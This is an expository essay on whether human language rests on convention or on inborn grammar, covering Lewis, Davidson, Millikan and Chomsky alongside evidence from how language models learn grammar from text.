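# Convention or built-in structure: what human language is, and what language models can learn of it from text

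## The question, and how a language model learns

Linguists and philosophers have long disagreed about what a human language is. On one view, English or Japanese is a set of shared conventions that every speaker learns, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. On another, human biology fixes the core of the grammar and children only fill in local details. On a third, grammar is real structure, but children build it from the language they hear, using general learning abilities. Until recently, evidence could come only from human learners, but language models now provide another source. A language model is a neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function) that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and nobody writes rules of grammar into it. What such a network learns, and from how much text, bears on what a learner needs to start with.

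### Four questions in one

"Convention or structure?" sounds like a single question. It runs together at least four:

- Are words arbitrary, with no natural link between their form and what they mean?
- Does convention hold a language in place?
- Do sentences have hierarchical structure, with phrases inside phrases, on top of their order in a line?
- Is any of that structure inborn?

English speakers say "dog" and French speakers say "chien". Neither sound resembles the animal, so the words are arbitrary. A convention is a regularity that people keep to because others do, when another regularity would have worked as well. Londoners say "dog" because other Londoners do, and "chien" would work fine if everyone switched. Arbitrariness and convention usually occur together, but not always. Someone who keeps a diary in a private cipher uses signs that are arbitrary but not conventional, since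 nobody else uses them. "Cuckoo" imitates the bird's call, so it isn't fully arbitrary, yet English speakers use that particular imitation because other English speakers do.

Hierarchy is easiest to see in an ambiguous sentence. In "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", either Frank swung a briefcase or the boy was carrying one. The words and their order are the same on both readings, and only the grouping differs:

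- Frank [hit [the boy] [with the briefcase]]
- Frank [hit [the boy with the briefcase]]

A textbook appendix, eCampusOntario's *PSRs and Flat Tree Structures*, makes the same point with "I saw someone with a telescope", and *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of ambiguity the most compelling evidence for hierarchical structure. The ambiguity alone isn't quite conclusive, because it could come from two senses of "with". Pronouns provide further evidence. In "Frank hit him with the briefcase", the briefcase is the weapon, because "him" replaces a whole noun phrase, which on the other reading would include the briefcase. Agreement also supports hierarchy, since English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", matching the verb to "keys", the head of the phrase, rather than to the nearer noun "cabinet". Linguists still argue about how much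 hierarchy matters compared with plain sequence, a debate that *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) describes as well known in the field.

Suppose sentences do have this structure. It still doesn't follow that anybody is born with it. In 2 + 3 × 4 the multiplication groups first, so arithmetic notation has structure inside structure too, and there the grouping is a convention that children learn at school. (A newborn's cry is the opposite case: inborn, with no phrases in it.)

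So a person can hold any combination of these answers. Someone who thinks grammar is inborn can still agree that the word "dog" is arbitrary and that English children learn it from the people around them. Sentences can also have phrases inside phrases even if grammar is learned convention, because the ways of grouping them may be conventions too. Proof that sentences are hierarchical would therefore refute neither view. The two sides disagree about how much of grammar, like vocabulary, is convention, and about what a child must already have before hearing any language in order to learn it.

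### Form, grammar and meaning

Form is the observable side of language: sounds, letters and their order. Grammar is the system that determines which of those sequences are sentences and how their words group. Meaning is what the sentences convey, including reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but has no sensible meaning, while "Me want eat now" is clear despite its bad grammar.

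A text file contains only form. It doesn't mark the phrases in a sentence or include the things that words refer to. If a model that learns from text acquires any grammar or meaning, it must have recovered it from sequences of characters. It could recover one without the other, so researchers can test them separately. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes an experiment in which Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words of ordinary sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. Neural networks still matched verbs to distant subjects nearly as well as before, so the networks can't have been relying mainly on what the sentences were about.

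### Predicting the next word

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", as Millière notes. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. At first, its predictions are no better than chance. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole body of text.

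Almost all current language models use a design called the Transformer. For each prediction, a Transformer computes how much weight to give every earlier word, so a verb's subject can get a lot of weight even when it appears much earlier in the sentence.

Treating tokens as whole words for simplicity, the probability of a text is a product of these predictions:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

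The bar means "given". The factorization is exact, since any probability over sequences factors this way, but a network's estimate of each factor can be right or wrong. Older models approximate each factor by ignoring all but the most recent words. The 5-gram baseline in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) conditions on at most the four preceding words. To predict "are" in "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are", it uses only "the old wooden cabinet", which leaves out "keys".

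Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives the words of "She opened the door" the probabilities 1/8, 1/32, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/4,096. Perplexity is the inverse of that probability, with an nth root so that longer texts don't automatically look worse:

perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n) = 4,096^(1/4) = 8

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty at each step was, on average, equal to that of a choice among eight equally likely words. If the model had given "door" a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would have been about 5.7. Researchers often work with logarithms instead. The surprisal of a word is its negative log probability. Here the surprisals are 3, 5, 1 and 3 bits, which average to 3 bits per word, and 2³ gives the same perplexity of 8.

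*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) follows the small open model Pythia-160m through its training. The model's perplexity on text outside the training data starts at about 63,000, roughly what it would get by guessing at random from its whole vocabulary, and ends at about 50.

Perplexity is a poor measure of grammar, though, because vocabulary affects it so much. Feng and Frank trained 144 small models, each on 100,000 words from the home recordings of one of 16 children. The models predicted speech from the home they were trained on better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word on average, or a factor of about 1.7 in perplexity. Almost 95% of that advantage came from words absent from the model's training sample. These words, which include names, household terms and words for rare objects, made up only about 6% of the test words. On a test of grammar, the differences between models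 trained on different children's recordings were small compared with the variation from one training run to the next.

### Scoring a minimal pair

Grammar is hard to test directly because low probability doesn't mean bad grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but was very improbable before Chomsky made it famous, and many common mistakes are quite probable. Researchers usually address this with minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one respect and only one is grammatical.

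A researcher can test a model on subject-verb agreement with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". The researcher gives the model the shared opening, "The keys to the cabinet", and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. If "are" gets 0.06 and "is" gets 0.02, the model passes, even though both probabilities are small and some other word may have a higher one. The opening includes "cabinet" because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would favor "is" and fail.

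Some pairs differ in more than one place, so comparing the probability of a single word is not enough. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) test questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against versions that front the wrong auxiliary verb, such as "Did the man who read the book will leave?" The scorer can instead add up the log probabilities of all the words in each sentence and compare the totals. If the good sentence totals −41 and the bad one −46, the model passes. Each extra word lowers the total, so this method tends to favour the shorter sentence when lengths differ. As a check, Feng and Frank also report scores averaged per token.

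A model's score is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing gives 50%. BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, has 67 types of pair with 1,000 examples of each. According to Millière, individual people agree with its answers an estimated 88.6% of the time, so models shouldn't be expected to score 100%. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that the BLiMP score rose from 48% to 74% over the same Pythia run in which perplexity fell to 50.

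Asking a language model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than grammar, because the answer also depends on the model's grasp of the word "grammatical" and its ability to put a judgement into words. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 this question and got low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu and colleagues then tested language models on the same sentences as minimal pairs, checking whether each model gave the good sentence more probability than the bad one. The models scored at or near the maximum on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding (a clause in the middle of another clause, as in "the rat the cat chased ran"), where people also do little better than chance. Critics reply that people judge a sentence good or bad without comparing it to another. Millière, who recounts the exchange, thinks the comparison is still informative,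 because the size of the difference in probability tracks human judgements. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show whether the bad sentence is ruled out for the model or merely less usual, a distinction that matters to those who believe grammar is inborn.

### How much language children and models get

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts a soft upper bound of a million words a month on the speech around a child, and a figure nearer 100,000 for children who hear little language. That gives between 6 and 60 million words by age five. Two other estimates that Yang and colleagues cite, 15 to 55 million and 10 to 35 million, fall inside this range.

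Models get far more. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. Counting three words to every four tokens, the comparison looks like this:

| Learner | Words of language |
|---|---|
| Child to age five, low estimate | 6 million |
| Child to age five, high estimate | 60 million |
| Well-read 20-year-old, high estimate | 400 million |
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 375 billion |
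| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | about 25 trillion |

The figure in the last row is about 400,000 times the high estimate for a five-year-old and 4 million times the low one. A person who heard a million words a month would need about two million years to hear that much. The fluency of a large commercial model is weak evidence about whether a child's input is enough to learn a language, so researchers who study this question train small models on tens of millions of words instead.

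Even then, a word of input to a child isn't equivalent to a word of input to a model. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that the comparison may mislead, because people meet language in a rich context and a text model gets only the text. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language too, so sight, at least, isn't essential. Another difference favors the models, which can train on the same text many times, while no child hears the same year of conversation over and over. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* observes that BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized collections of text, limited the amount of text but not the number of passes through it. Feng and Frank ran their scaling experiments for 20 passes.

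Children also learn more from each word they hear as they grow older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a handful of mentions at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted growth curves to the vocabularies of 1,841 children and found that they learned more from each additional stretch of experience than from the one before. Small models trained on 24 million words of speech to children did not speed up in this way. This result is about vocabulary, and grammar might behave differently.

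The phrase "trained on text alone" accurately describes many small research models and the first stage of some larger ones. The leading models of late 2026 also learn from images and from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of open models describe these steps. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) starts from models trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and continues their training on a mixture of text, images and audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) presents a family of "natively multimodal" models, meaning that they are designed to handle images or sound as well as text. DeepSeek follows next-token prediction with practice on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning. When a leading chatbot writes a flawless paragraph, nobody can tell from the paragraph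 how much of that ability came from text.

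## The view that a language is a convention

In Plato's dialogue *Cratylus*, Hermogenes thinks that the correct name for a thing is whatever people agree to call it, while Cratylus thinks that each thing has a name that suits it by nature. Socrates spends much of the dialogue looking for sounds that imitate what they name, but eventually concedes that names depend partly on convention. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure gave Hermogenes' view its modern form in lectures that colleagues published in 1916 as the *Course in General Linguistics*. He held that a word joins a sound pattern to a concept by an arbitrary link. He knew about imitative words like "cuckoo" but thought them marginal. Researchers have since measured how common the exceptions are.

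If nature doesn't link words to their meanings, something else must. Explaining the link by agreement leads to a regress, because people can't agree on a first language unless they already have a language to do it in. Rousseau, Russell and Quine all saw this difficulty, as Armstrong (2016) recounts in *Coordination, Triangulation, and Language Use*. The American philosopher David Lewis set out to show how a convention can arise without any agreement, first in the book *Convention* (1969) and then in the paper "Languages and Language" (1975). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still calls Lewis's framework the received view.

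### Lewis's definition

Lewis uses "language" in two senses and then connects them. In the first sense, a language is a mathematical function that takes sentences and returns meanings. One such function pairs "Snow is white" with the condition that snow is white, and another pairs it with the condition that grass is purple. These functions exist whether or not anyone uses them, just as functions on the whole numbers do. Most of the possible functions could never be a human language, for instance because some have infinitely many words. In the second sense, a language is something a population does. Lewis wanted to know what Londoners do that makes the first function their language, rather than the second.

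His answer starts from coordination problems, situations in which each person wants to match what the others do and more than one way of matching would work. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road want either both to keep left or both to keep right, and neither cares much which. They may solve the problem the first time by luck, or because one solution stands out. The next time, they have a precedent, and each can expect the other to follow it. The regress doesn't start because nobody has to propose anything.

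A regularity in what a population does or believes is a convention, for Lewis, when it meets six conditions, with allowance for a few exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idiolects* (2004) lists them, in substance, as follows:

1. Members of the population conform to the regularity.
2. Each of them believes that the others conform.
3. That belief gives each of them a reason to conform too.
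4. They would rather have everyone conform than nearly everyone.
5. Some other regularity could have met conditions 3 and 4 just as well.
6. All of this is mutual knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Condition 3 excludes habits that people would keep whatever others did, such as wearing a coat in winter. Condition 4 excludes arrangements that tempt people to be the one exception, such as paying the bus fare, if each passenger would rather ride free while everybody else pays. Driving on the agreed side of the road meets this condition, because drivers don't want to be the only one on the wrong side. Condition 5 introduces arbitrariness.

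For Lewis, the regularity behind a language L is that its speakers are truthful and trusting in L, not that they say particular words, since people say different things all day. Being truthful in L means uttering a sentence only if you believe what it means in L, and being trusting in L means believing what other people's sentences mean in L. Lewis's 1969 book included only truthfulness, and he added trust in 1975. Londoners speak English because they are mostly truthful and trusting in English, expect this of each other, and would have been as well served by Japanese if everyone around them had used that. People can lie, but lying works only because most people are trusting most of the time.

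This claim is about which language a population has, and it allows for other influences on how people use language. Keiser notes in *On Meaning Without Use* that physiology and historical events also help determine that use. A convention of truthfulness in English could hold among speakers whether much of their grammar is inborn or none of it is.

### Two flags and sixteen pairs of strategies

Lewis's signalling game is a minimal case of communication. Suppose a lookout on a cliff can see whether a shoal of herring is to the east or the west, and the two are equally likely. The crew in the boat below can't see the fish. The lookout can raise a red flag or a blue one, and the crew can row east or west. Both profit if the boat goes to the fish, and otherwise neither does.

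The lookout has four strategies, because there are two flags to choose from in each of two situations. The crew also has four, because it can go in either of two directions in response to each flag. The table gives the share of days on which the crew finds the fish under each of the sixteen pairs of strategies.

| Lookout's strategy | Crew: east on red, west on blue | Crew: west on red, east on blue | Crew: always east | Crew: always west |
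|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for east, blue for west | **100%** | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Blue for east, red for west | 0% | **100%** | 50% | 50% |
| Always red | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always blue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only two pairs always succeed, and game theorists call these two signalling systems. The choice between them is arbitrary because the payoff depends on where the fish are and where the boat goes, not on the colour of the flag. Swapping the colours turns one system into the other. But once a crew and a lookout have settled on one, neither can switch alone and still succeed. If the lookout reverses the flags without telling the crew, their success rate drops from 100% to 0%.

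The table also shows that a convention isn't guaranteed. If the lookout always raises red and the crew always rows east, they find the fish half the time. Every cell in that row and that column is 50%, so they can't do better unless both change strategy.

Lewis's players reach a convention by reasoning about each other's expectations. Later work, especially by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, replaced this reasoning with simple learning by players who have no beliefs about each other. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes the standard version with urns. The lookout has one urn for "fish east" and one for "fish west", each holding a red ball and a blue ball. The crew has an urn for each flag, each holding an east ball and a west ball. Every day each side draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the boat finds the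 fish, each side adds another ball of the kind it drew. The first draw from an urn is 50:50. After one success, the chance of drawing the same kind of ball from that urn is 2/3, and after two in a row it is 3/4. Chance early successes are reinforced in this way until the flags carry information. In a finished signalling system each flag carries one bit, enough to settle which of two equally likely situations holds.

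### How signals get parts

Human languages are compositional, which means that the meaning of an expression depends on what its parts mean and how they combine. A flag that stands for a whole situation isn't much like a sentence, because it has no parts with meanings of their own. Several researchers have tried to produce signals with parts from the same kind of game, but this has proved harder than it looks.

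Freeborn gives the example of a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment, another signals the colour, and the receiver has to identify the outfit from both signals. With ordinary urn learning, the receiver can come to do this perfectly, and it seems to understand "red" and "dress". Suppose the colour sender then forgets "red" and starts to say "rouge". Anyone who understood "dress" would still know that the professor was in a dress of some colour. This receiver cannot infer even that, because it has an urn for each *pair* of signals and none for "dress" alone, so it treats "dress" plus "rouge" as a new signal.

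There are four possible outfits, so a full message carries two bits. Half of the messages contain the lost word. A receiver that interpreted each word separately would keep one of the two bits in those messages, so it would lose half a bit on average. In Freeborn's simulation, the standard receiver loses almost a full bit. The philosopher Travis LaCroix had used the same argument to conclude that earlier models of this type weren't compositional. Freeborn agrees about those models but disagrees about the prospects for compositional ones.

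One solution is to give the receiver an urn for each word. "Red" and "dress" then both favour the red dress, while the blue dress and the red suit get support from one word each. If the receiver chooses in proportion to that support, it is right only half the time, so Freeborn adds a rule that increases the best-supported option's advantage. With this rule, the game reaches a signalling system. The result is in effect a very small neural network. Another receiver keeps track of both whole messages and their parts. It retains the meaning of "dress" when the unfamiliar word "rouge" appears, but only if it starts by assuming that an unfamiliar word doesn't change the meaning of the word next to it.

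Other researchers have changed different parts of the game. Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms penalize the senders for every signal, which pushes them to divide the work between them. Franke has success with one signal also reinforce similar signals. Steinert-Threlkeld trains neural networks on a game in which one signal comes to pick out a dimension, such as size, and another to mean its top or bottom. That is closer to grammar than the professor's wardrobe, because the second signal modifies the first rather than just adding a separate fact.

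The standard receiver had perfect success without understanding any parts, so successful coordination isn't enough to produce compositional understanding. Something in the learner or in the costs of the game has to make the parts matter. In the learner, this would be an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another that fits the same data. Humans evidently have such a bias. In experiments by Kirby, Cornish and Smith, which Freeborn cites, people quickly settled on signals with parts that they could recombine. The models don't show that the bias must be specific to language, since Freeborn's receivers could as easily learn "either red or a dress, but not both".

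### Which rules does a convention fix?

Lewis needs compositional meanings because a population can coordinate on a function only if its members can work out what meaning the function assigns to each sentence. English has no longest sentence, so speakers with finite memories can't learn these meanings as a list and need a finite set of word meanings and rules. Lewis had offered a general format for such rules in *General Semantics* (1970), designed to suit a great variety of possible languages and to make no strong claim about actual ones.

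In "Languages and Language", Lewis thought that convention does not pick out one particular set of rules. Two grammars can produce exactly the same sentences with the same meanings, and he saw no promising way to make objective sense of the claim that a population uses one of them and not the other. In a simplified example, one grammar groups "red wooden box" as red [wooden box] and another as [red wooden] box, and on both the phrase applies to boxes that are red and wooden. A linguist might find some other sentence that separates the two groupings, but Lewis's point is about grammars that agree on every sentence. Truthfulness and trust don't determine which of these grammars a population uses, because being truthful depends on what sentences mean, not on which rules produce those meanings. Lewis also thought that a population could use a language even if nobody had a grammar represented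 in their head.

He later had to give rules a bigger role. The trouble, which the philosopher Stephen Schiffer raised, was that people never use most sentences. Take English and a rival function that matches it on every sentence anyone will ever say, but assigns wild meanings to sentences of more than a thousand words. Nobody utters those sentences, so nobody utters them falsely, and English speakers are trivially truthful in both languages. Lewis first tried to separate them by tiny differences in probability. On this proposal, people trust a sentence S in L to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

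P(S is uttered | S is true in L) / P(S is uttered | S is false in L)

Lewis (1992) abandoned that idea in *Meaning Without Use*. If someone uttered a thousand words of nested clauses, listeners would assume the speaker was filibustering, trying to win a bet or having a breakdown, whether or not the sentence was true. The ratio would therefore be about 1 for both English and its rival.

In the replacement, use fixes the meanings of the sentences that people actually use, those meanings fix the rules, and the rules fix the meanings of everything else. But a finite stock of used sentences fits endlessly many sets of rules. Lewis's example is English with an added rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. He calls this a "bent" grammar, calls the grammars that linguists would actually propose "straight", and says that going on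 in the same way means going on by straight rules. He doesn't define straightness further, but accepts it as a distinction that the theory has to start with.

Lewis thinks that even if the grammar in people's brains turned out to be bent, the straight rules would still give the right answers about English. Otherwise, he reasons, the answer to every question about syntax would depend on the brain's hidden workings. Chomsky, by contrast, takes those workings to be the subject matter of linguistics. For the dispute about grammar, this seems to be the least developed part of Lewis's theory. A learner who has heard only the used sentences also has to extend the pattern to new sentences in the straight way, and convention doesn't explain why anyone does. Armstrong, who is broadly on Lewis's side, grants that Lewis arguably never gave an adequate account of the conventions of grammar.

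### Mrs Malaprop

In Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, Mrs Malaprop prides herself on "a nice derangement of epitaphs". Captain Absolute understands that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, used the phrase as the title of a 1986 paper, in which he concluded that "there is no such thing as a language", at least if languages are what many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

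Davidson's target is the idea that people understand each other because they learned the same meanings beforehand. He is concerned with what he calls first meaning, the meaning that a listener needs before drawing any further conclusions. (If a reference letter praises only a candidate's English and punctuality, the first meaning is about English and punctuality, and the hint that the candidate is weak comes afterwards.) He then separates two "theories", or ways of interpreting a speaker's words. The prior theory is what each person brings to the conversation, which for the speaker means her idea of how the listener will take her words. The passing theory is what they use for this particular remark. For the word "epitaph", they look like this:

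| | Mrs Malaprop | Captain Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Prior theory | epithet | epitaph |
| Passing theory | epithet | epithet |

On the conventional picture, first meanings should be shared, systematic and in place in advance. The prior theories are in place in advance but aren't shared, and Absolute made up his passing theory, which is shared, on the spot. He got from one to the other by noticing a similar-sounding word that made sense. Davidson thinks that no set of rules captures that skill, because it draws on general intelligence. Slips of the tongue, half-finished sentences and unfamiliar names require the same kind of improvisation as malapropisms, and no two people have quite the same vocabulary. So, for Davidson, conventions are useful to language but not essential to it.

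Defenders of Lewis have two main replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that truthfulness and trust survive the malapropism. Absolute looks for a better reading only because he assumes that Mrs Malaprop is saying something she believes. He also keeps her syntax. "A nice derangement of epitaphs" and "a nice arrangement of epithets" have the same structure, and he has to rely on it to see which words need replacing. This helps anyone who wants to separate grammar from word meaning, since Absolute reinterprets only two nouns.

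Armstrong argues that Davidson mistook conventions for things people must learn in advance. Lewis designed his account to show how a new convention can begin, and he allowed that one might last only a few minutes between two people. Suppose a stranger's dog jumps up at you and the stranger says, "Mupsy loves to greet strangers with a lick." The two of you now have a convention for "Mupsy" that you didn't have a moment ago, because each of you expects the other to use the name for the same dog next time. Likewise, Absolute and Mrs Malaprop could go on using "epitaph" to mean epithet all evening, and this would be a convention between the two of them even though it conflicts with the dictionary. The parties to a convention also don't have to do the same thing. Two friends can converse with one speaking only Armenian and the other only French, so long as each understands the other.

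Armstrong concedes that a new convention can't explain the remark that created it. The first use of "Mupsy" was understood because of the expectations of two people who could both see the dog. This is a real concession to Davidson, but his view has trouble explaining why some words are easy to interpret and still wrong. English speakers accept "I caught a student trying to whiskey the punch", though they may never have heard "whiskey" used as a verb. Many of them reject "she was able to airplane to Australia" and "I immediately goed for a run". The usual explanation is that an established form, here "fly" or "went", blocks a new one with the same meaning. If all that mattered were whether two people could converge on a meaning at the time, "goed" should be fine, because anyone would understand it. It is wrong because of the history of the language. Davidson seems right that shared conventions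 aren't enough for understanding, but wrong that they explain nothing.

### How much do speakers have to know?

Lewis's sixth condition looks too demanding for ordinary speakers, let alone two-year-olds. The philosopher Tyler Burge raised a version of this objection in 1975, describing an isolated community whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. They don't know that an alternative would have worked, so they fail the condition, yet their words are surely as conventional as anyone else's. Lewis has a partial defence, because his "common knowledge" requires only that people have reasons to believe these things, even if they never form the beliefs. This helps less with Burge's community, who have thought about the question and got it wrong, than with people who haven't thought about it.

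Moore (2013) argues that Lewisian accounts overstate what someone must know to take part in a convention, and that children can learn what they do need to know by imitation. This would fit the fact that human children imitate well and have many conventions, while other great apes imitate poorly and have few.

Ruth Millikan drops the knowledge requirement altogether. *Language Conventions Made Simple* defines a natural convention as a pattern that people reproduce and that spreads partly because of precedent, rather than because it is the best pattern for the job. Putting candles on a birthday cake would be an example. People do it because other people did, and no one needs to work out what the other guests expect. This definition keeps something like condition 5 but drops conditions 2, 3 and 6. It also drops condition 1, because most people needn't conform. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism*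 notes that speakers often use a form for some irregular purpose, and that hearers often don't believe what they are told. For Millikan, the pattern is still a convention as long as it succeeds often enough for people to keep reproducing it.

Lewis can explain why a speaker who drifts away from the convention has a reason to come back, because other people stop understanding. Millikan can say the same about words, where coordination matters, but her definition of a convention doesn't include it. Still, her weaker definition covers Burge's community, small children and the urn players, all of which are a problem for Lewis's definition as it stands. Millikan's looks like the better choice for describing how a language persists.

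*Convention for One Thought* challenges even the requirement of a population, arguing that one person can have conventions as a solution to coordination problems. The diary in a private cipher might then count as conventional after all, because the person writing it today has to coordinate with the same person reading it next year, much as the lookout does with the crew.

### A learner with only the flags

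Suppose a learner has the lookout's log for a whole season, which lists the flags (red, blue, blue, red and so on) but doesn't mention fish or boats. The shoals lie east and west equally often, so both signalling systems produce logs with the same statistics, and the learner can't tell from a log of any length whether red means east. If the fish were in the east on 70% of days, the learner could work out what red means from which flag was more common, but would need to know the 70% figure from some other source.

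In Lewis's terms, a language is a set of pairs, each matching a sentence with a meaning, and a text contains only the sentences. Arbitrariness makes the meanings harder to recover, since the form of a word gives almost no clue to what it means. A library holds far more than a log of two flags, including sentences that define words and relate thousands of them to one another. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of the meaning a learner can recover from that.

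Text is better evidence of grammar than of what words refer to. The precedents that block "goed" are in the text, where writers repeatedly use "went" in places "goed" would have fitted. If the rules of English are conventions of form, then text is a direct record of people following them, and a learner can study it without encountering the things that words describe. A language model that learns and reproduces these patterns also comes close to meeting Millikan's requirements for taking part in a convention, though this does not show that it meets Lewis's conditions on belief and reasons.

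A network can fit every sentence in its training text and still follow a bent rule, like the one about cabbages, for sentences nobody has used. The text would contain no evidence against that rule. To find out whether the network has learned the straight rules, researchers have to test it on sentences unlike the ones it was trained on.

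## The view that grammar is built into the human mind

Lewis assumed that people extend a language by straight rules rather than bent ones. The American linguist Noam Chomsky tries to explain why they do. On his view, a child's brain can acquire only certain kinds of grammar, so the child never considers most of the rules that would fit the sentences it has heard. Chomsky uses the term "universal grammar" for the part of this ability that is inborn and specific to language.

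### The grammar in one speaker's head

Chomsky thinks linguists should study the I-language ("I" for "internal" and "individual"), which is the grammatical system in one speaker's mind. He contrasts it with E-language ("E" for "external"), which covers most things outside the head that theorists have called a language, including Saussure's pairings of sounds with concepts and Lewis's functions from sentences to meanings. A grammar in Chomsky's sense describes part of someone's brain, though far more abstractly than a chemist would. The main question is how that part gets from its initial state, which he takes to be the same in nearly all infants, to its mature state in a speaker of Hungarian or Tagalog.

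Chomsky separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands, which also depends on memory and attention, among other things. Someone who loses track of a long sentence still has the same grammar afterwards. Chomsky therefore treats speech as evidence about competence, but thinks too many other causes affect speech for it to be a good subject for a theory. He later moved away from these two terms, partly because "competence" sounds like a grade, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The distinction still matters for language models because the text they learn from is a record of performance.

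On this view, "English" is only a convenient label for many similar I-languages. Some dialects in the Netherlands are closer to the German spoken across the border than to the Dutch of the coast, yet they count as Dutch. Serbo-Croatian very quickly stopped counting as one language when politics changed, though people's speech barely did. Chomsky objects that such borders between languages follow politics. Vagueness alone wouldn't be a problem, since many sciences deal with vague borders. Describing "English" also seems to require deciding which usage is correct. Most dictionaries define "livid" as bluish or pale, while most English speakers think it means red, and a linguist who calls either meaning correct is telling people who use the other how to speak.

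This view makes it hard to say what a mistake is. A child who says "goed" is following their own I-language perfectly. Critics object that if competence is whatever the speaker's brain contains, nobody can be incompetent. Chomsky replies that he uses "competence" in a technical sense. He can add that the child's I-language differs from the parents' and will change. That may be all a biologist needs, but it leaves out the ordinary fact that the child has got something wrong about how other people talk.

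### What Chomsky has against convention

Chomsky accepts that language is partly a social product, but he doesn't accept that convention explains grammar. If a linguist had described every state that a child's language faculty passes through on the way to adulthood, he thinks it would explain nothing more to add that the child has joined the convention of speaking English. He also doubts that a child could learn the convention by observation alone, since the sentences it hears also fit rules that differ from the real ones in cases it hasn't heard.

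His view also conflicts with Lewis's requirement that a convention have an alternative that would have worked just as well. If no community of children could acquire certain rules, those rules aren't real alternatives, and the rules people follow instead aren't conventional.

This still leaves a lot to convention, including words such as "dog" and "chien". Word endings vary so much between languages that children must learn most of them from what they hear, as Dupre notes in *Innateness and Language*. English speakers make a question by moving a verb and Japanese speakers by adding a particle, and no one thinks a baby is born knowing which to do. Universal grammar is supposed only to limit the kinds of rules that are possible.

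### Public languages as a subject for science

Many philosophers and linguists think that Chomsky's case proves less than he wants it to. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language*, accepts that I-languages are worth studying but denies that they are the only thing worth studying. An economist who studies wages in the North of England has to draw a somewhat arbitrary line around the North, but the study can still be good science. Sociolinguists study how dialects influence each other, which nobody could learn by studying one speaker's mind. Grindrod also borrows Millikan's suggestion that a public language is a tangle of overlapping conventions that cluster in communities. On that view, public language exists even if "English" does not name anything exact.

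Grindrod then argues that language models could serve as scientific models of a public language, which researchers would study in place of the language itself. Ecologists similarly studied predators and prey in the Adriatic using a pair of equations for their numbers. Grindrod thinks language models suit this role because their training text records how a whole community uses the language. To turn such a model into a theory, researchers would still have to work out which parts of the network correspond to which features of the language.

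One objection is that a language model only models the text it was trained on. Grindrod replies that developers judge their models on tasks outside that text and use training methods that discourage memorization. A network that could only reproduce its training text would do badly on new sentences.

Grindrod seems right that I-languages aren't the only possible subject for linguistics. But that doesn't settle where grammar comes from, because biology could still limit the form of the conventions a community shares. Grindrod also grants that if there is a universal grammar, models learn language very differently from people, since engineers could train one on a language that no child could acquire. A network could therefore model public English well and still be a poor model of how a child learns English.

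### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's main argument for inborn grammar is that what children hear is too little to fix the grammar they reliably acquire. Dupre sets it out in steps, which in plainer words are:

1. Children come to know some fact about their language.
2. They hear a certain body of speech, in certain situations.
3. They have general learning abilities, such as noticing patterns and keeping track of frequencies.
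4. Those abilities, applied to that speech, aren't enough to learn the fact.
5. So something inborn must make up the difference.
6. The inborn contribution is specific to language.

Proponents must make the argument separately for each fact about grammar. Opponents can reply that children don't know the fact, that they hear more than the argument assumes, or that general learning is more powerful than it looks. The inference to "inborn" in step 5 can also fail. When the data fit several rules, a child needs something besides the data to choose among them, but may have learned it earlier, as Pearl points out in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*.

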